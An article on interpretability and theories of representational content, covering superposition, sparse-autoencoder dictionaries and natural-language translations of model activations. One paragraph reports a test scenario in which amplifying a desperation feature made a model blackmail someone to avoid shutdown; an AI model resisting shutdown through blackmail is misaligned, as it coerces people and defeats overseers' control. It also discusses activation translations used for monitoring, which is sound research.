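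Looking for the units that read a pattern of activity can also count against a claim about its content. In a well-known early example of superposition, from an image-recognition network, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of units for dogs. Researchers assumed that later units could recover the car from that combination. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing in the network reads the combination. If so, a consumer-based theory of content implies that the dog units don't jointly represent a car, even if a researcher could decode one from their activity.

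### Can training supply a function?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token in a text, and developers then train them further to respond in particular ways. Each training step adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the errors on recent examples. Connections therefore tend to persist because of their effects on the output, unlike in Hebbian learning. So a backward-looking theory can assign functions to many parts of a trained network, even though the network has no ancestors.

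However, training doesn't narrow a feature's possible contents to one. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature persisted because it made words such as "San Francisco" easier to predict. Its function could be to indicate the bridge, text about the bridge, or the words likely to come next. These nearly always occur together in the training data, as flies, food and small dark moving things do in a frog's environment. They would separate in a hoax article about a second Golden Gate Bridge, where the feature might correctly predict the words even though no such bridge exists.

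Either the bridge itself or the third content could explain the feature's response to pictures, since a picture of the bridge also makes the words "Golden Gate" more likely in a description.

Function is more useful for assigning content when a unit responds to unrelated things. If a unit responds to cats and to cars, researchers can cancel only its response to cars and measure whether the network's predictions get worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the response to cars may be a side effect of the weights that detect cats. If they do, the response is useful now, which is enough for a forward-looking theory of function. A backward-looking theory also requires evidence that training preserved the response because it was useful. Researchers can look for this evidence by following the same unit through copies of the network saved during training, which Wójcik and colleagues couldn't do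 with neurons.

Cammarata has followed units as they change and describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know this history. If each extension improved the network's predictions, the response to the phrase is part of the unit's function and not an error in detecting letters.

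Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity arises like this. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90 percent of poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs. The percentages depend on how weak a response has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job. They differ sharply from the results for the units that Templeton and colleagues sampled, though the models and scoring methods were different. If Cammarata is right, researchers could often study a network's own units instead of a dictionary.

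A dictionary feature, unlike a unit, results from two training processes. The first shaped the network's activity, and the second found a direction that helps an autoencoder reconstruct that activity. If nothing in the original network uses the activity along that direction, helping the autoencoder doesn't give the direction a function in the network.

### A dictionary in place of the experimenter's variables

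In experiments on mixed selectivity, the researcher decides in advance which variables to analyze. The features in a learned dictionary come from the network's activity instead, but the researcher still chooses the size of the dictionary, the strength of the penalty and the training data.

A dictionary's size affects how finely its features divide the same content. The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had one feature for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them.

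Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training data. According to Templeton and colleagues, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. But the model may still represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would specify New York City.

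The penalty on activations can also create conjunctions that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents red along the direction (1, 0) and square along (0, 1), so that a red square produces the activity (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries of length-1 directions that both rebuild this activity perfectly.

| Dictionary | Activations for a red square | Penalty (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
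| Red, square | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Red, square, red square | 0, 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

If red squares are common, training favors the larger dictionary, whose "red" feature doesn't respond to red squares. The interaction term for that feature is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the feature appears to have nonlinear mixed selectivity for color and shape, although the network only adds the two. Researchers call this failure to respond "absorption". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists it among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random numbers.

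Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, but this can mislead. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, and found that the sentences that most activated a unit could suggest one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They also found that random directions can look as coherent as trained units. A theme shared by a handful of sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes that theme.

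A 2026 test suggests that the problem extends to dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A dictionary's good overall scores are therefore weak support for any particular feature, though the result doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an illusion. A useful control would be to run the tests used on the bridge feature on the best-matching feature from a nearly random dictionary.

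### Philosophers on content in language models

Some philosophers have adapted criteria from the study of brains to language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. The code-error feature seems to meet all three criteria. The bridge feature clearly carries information, but evidence that the model normally uses that information would require removing the feature as well as amplifying it.

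Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should also look for attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and desires. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge represents at most a concept. The feature might be active whether the model treats "the bridge is red" as true, treats it as false, or merely quotes someone saying it. Labeling every active feature wouldn't distinguish these cases.

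Anthropic's researchers found a similar difference among features related to desperation. In a test scenario where an AI system could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, amplifying one of these features made the model blackmail someone, but amplifying the others did not. The feature that led to blackmail fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. This is evidence that the features play different roles, but not that the model desires anything.

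Šekrst and Geld are more doubtful about attributing beliefs. If researchers change a state and the model's choice changes, the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output, because all three would respond to the change in the same way.

### What would make a translation into text correct?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift toward work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses these translations for monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Google DeepMind's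 team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activity into text. One copy of the model turns the activity at one token into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the second rebuilds the activity more accurately. After training, the rebuilt activity accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original.

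Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what the activity encodes, and so nobody can check a translation directly. However, rebuilding can succeed even when the text is false. Suppose the first copy writes "mouse" whenever the model is planning to write "rabbit", and "rabbit" whenever it is planning to write "mouse". The second copy could learn to reverse the swap and rebuild the activity perfectly, although every translation would be false. The prism glasses raise the same problem for mutual information. Šekrst and Geld point out more generally that a text can identify a state without correctly describing what the state does.

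In practice, two other parts of the method discourage such codes. Both copies first train on ordinary summaries of text the model has just read, and a penalty then keeps the first copy's writing close to that style. This keeps the translations in normal English, but it also means training starts from descriptions of the input rather than of what the model does with it.

Intervening on a model's activity can detect whether translations of that activity swap two concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a model to complete a rhyme, and a translation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the translation's references to rabbits and carrots into references to mice and cheese, then reconstructed the activity from the original and edited translations. They scaled the difference to a chosen strength and added it to the model's own activity. When the change was strong enough,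 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. If the translations had swapped the two animals, the edit should have pushed the model the other way. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the translation captured the plan partially at best.

A translation may have the right overall theme but contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, it might wrongly say that the text mentions a particular king. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made translations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activity and grounded in it. This is stricter than judging the translation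 as a whole, but it deliberately leaves out whether the claim describes the model's later processing, which a theory based on readers would also require.

Checking translations against the input can mislead, because a correct translation of a mistaken state may be a false statement about the world. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian when a user had written in English. The translations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, although the text contained only weak evidence for this. A simple fact-check would count that as an invented detail, but the model did answer in Russian, and it still did so after the researchers replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers also used the translations to find faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language.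 These findings make it more likely that the translation was accurate and the model was wrong about the user.

To tell the two kinds of error apart, researchers could remove the part of the activity that corresponds to the doubtful claim. If the model stopped answering in Russian, the mistake would probably be the model's own. If nothing changed, the error would more likely come from the translation, though the model might also carry the same information elsewhere. The test would work for a claim about the whole layer's activity, which is what these translations describe, but it wouldn't assign content to any single unit.
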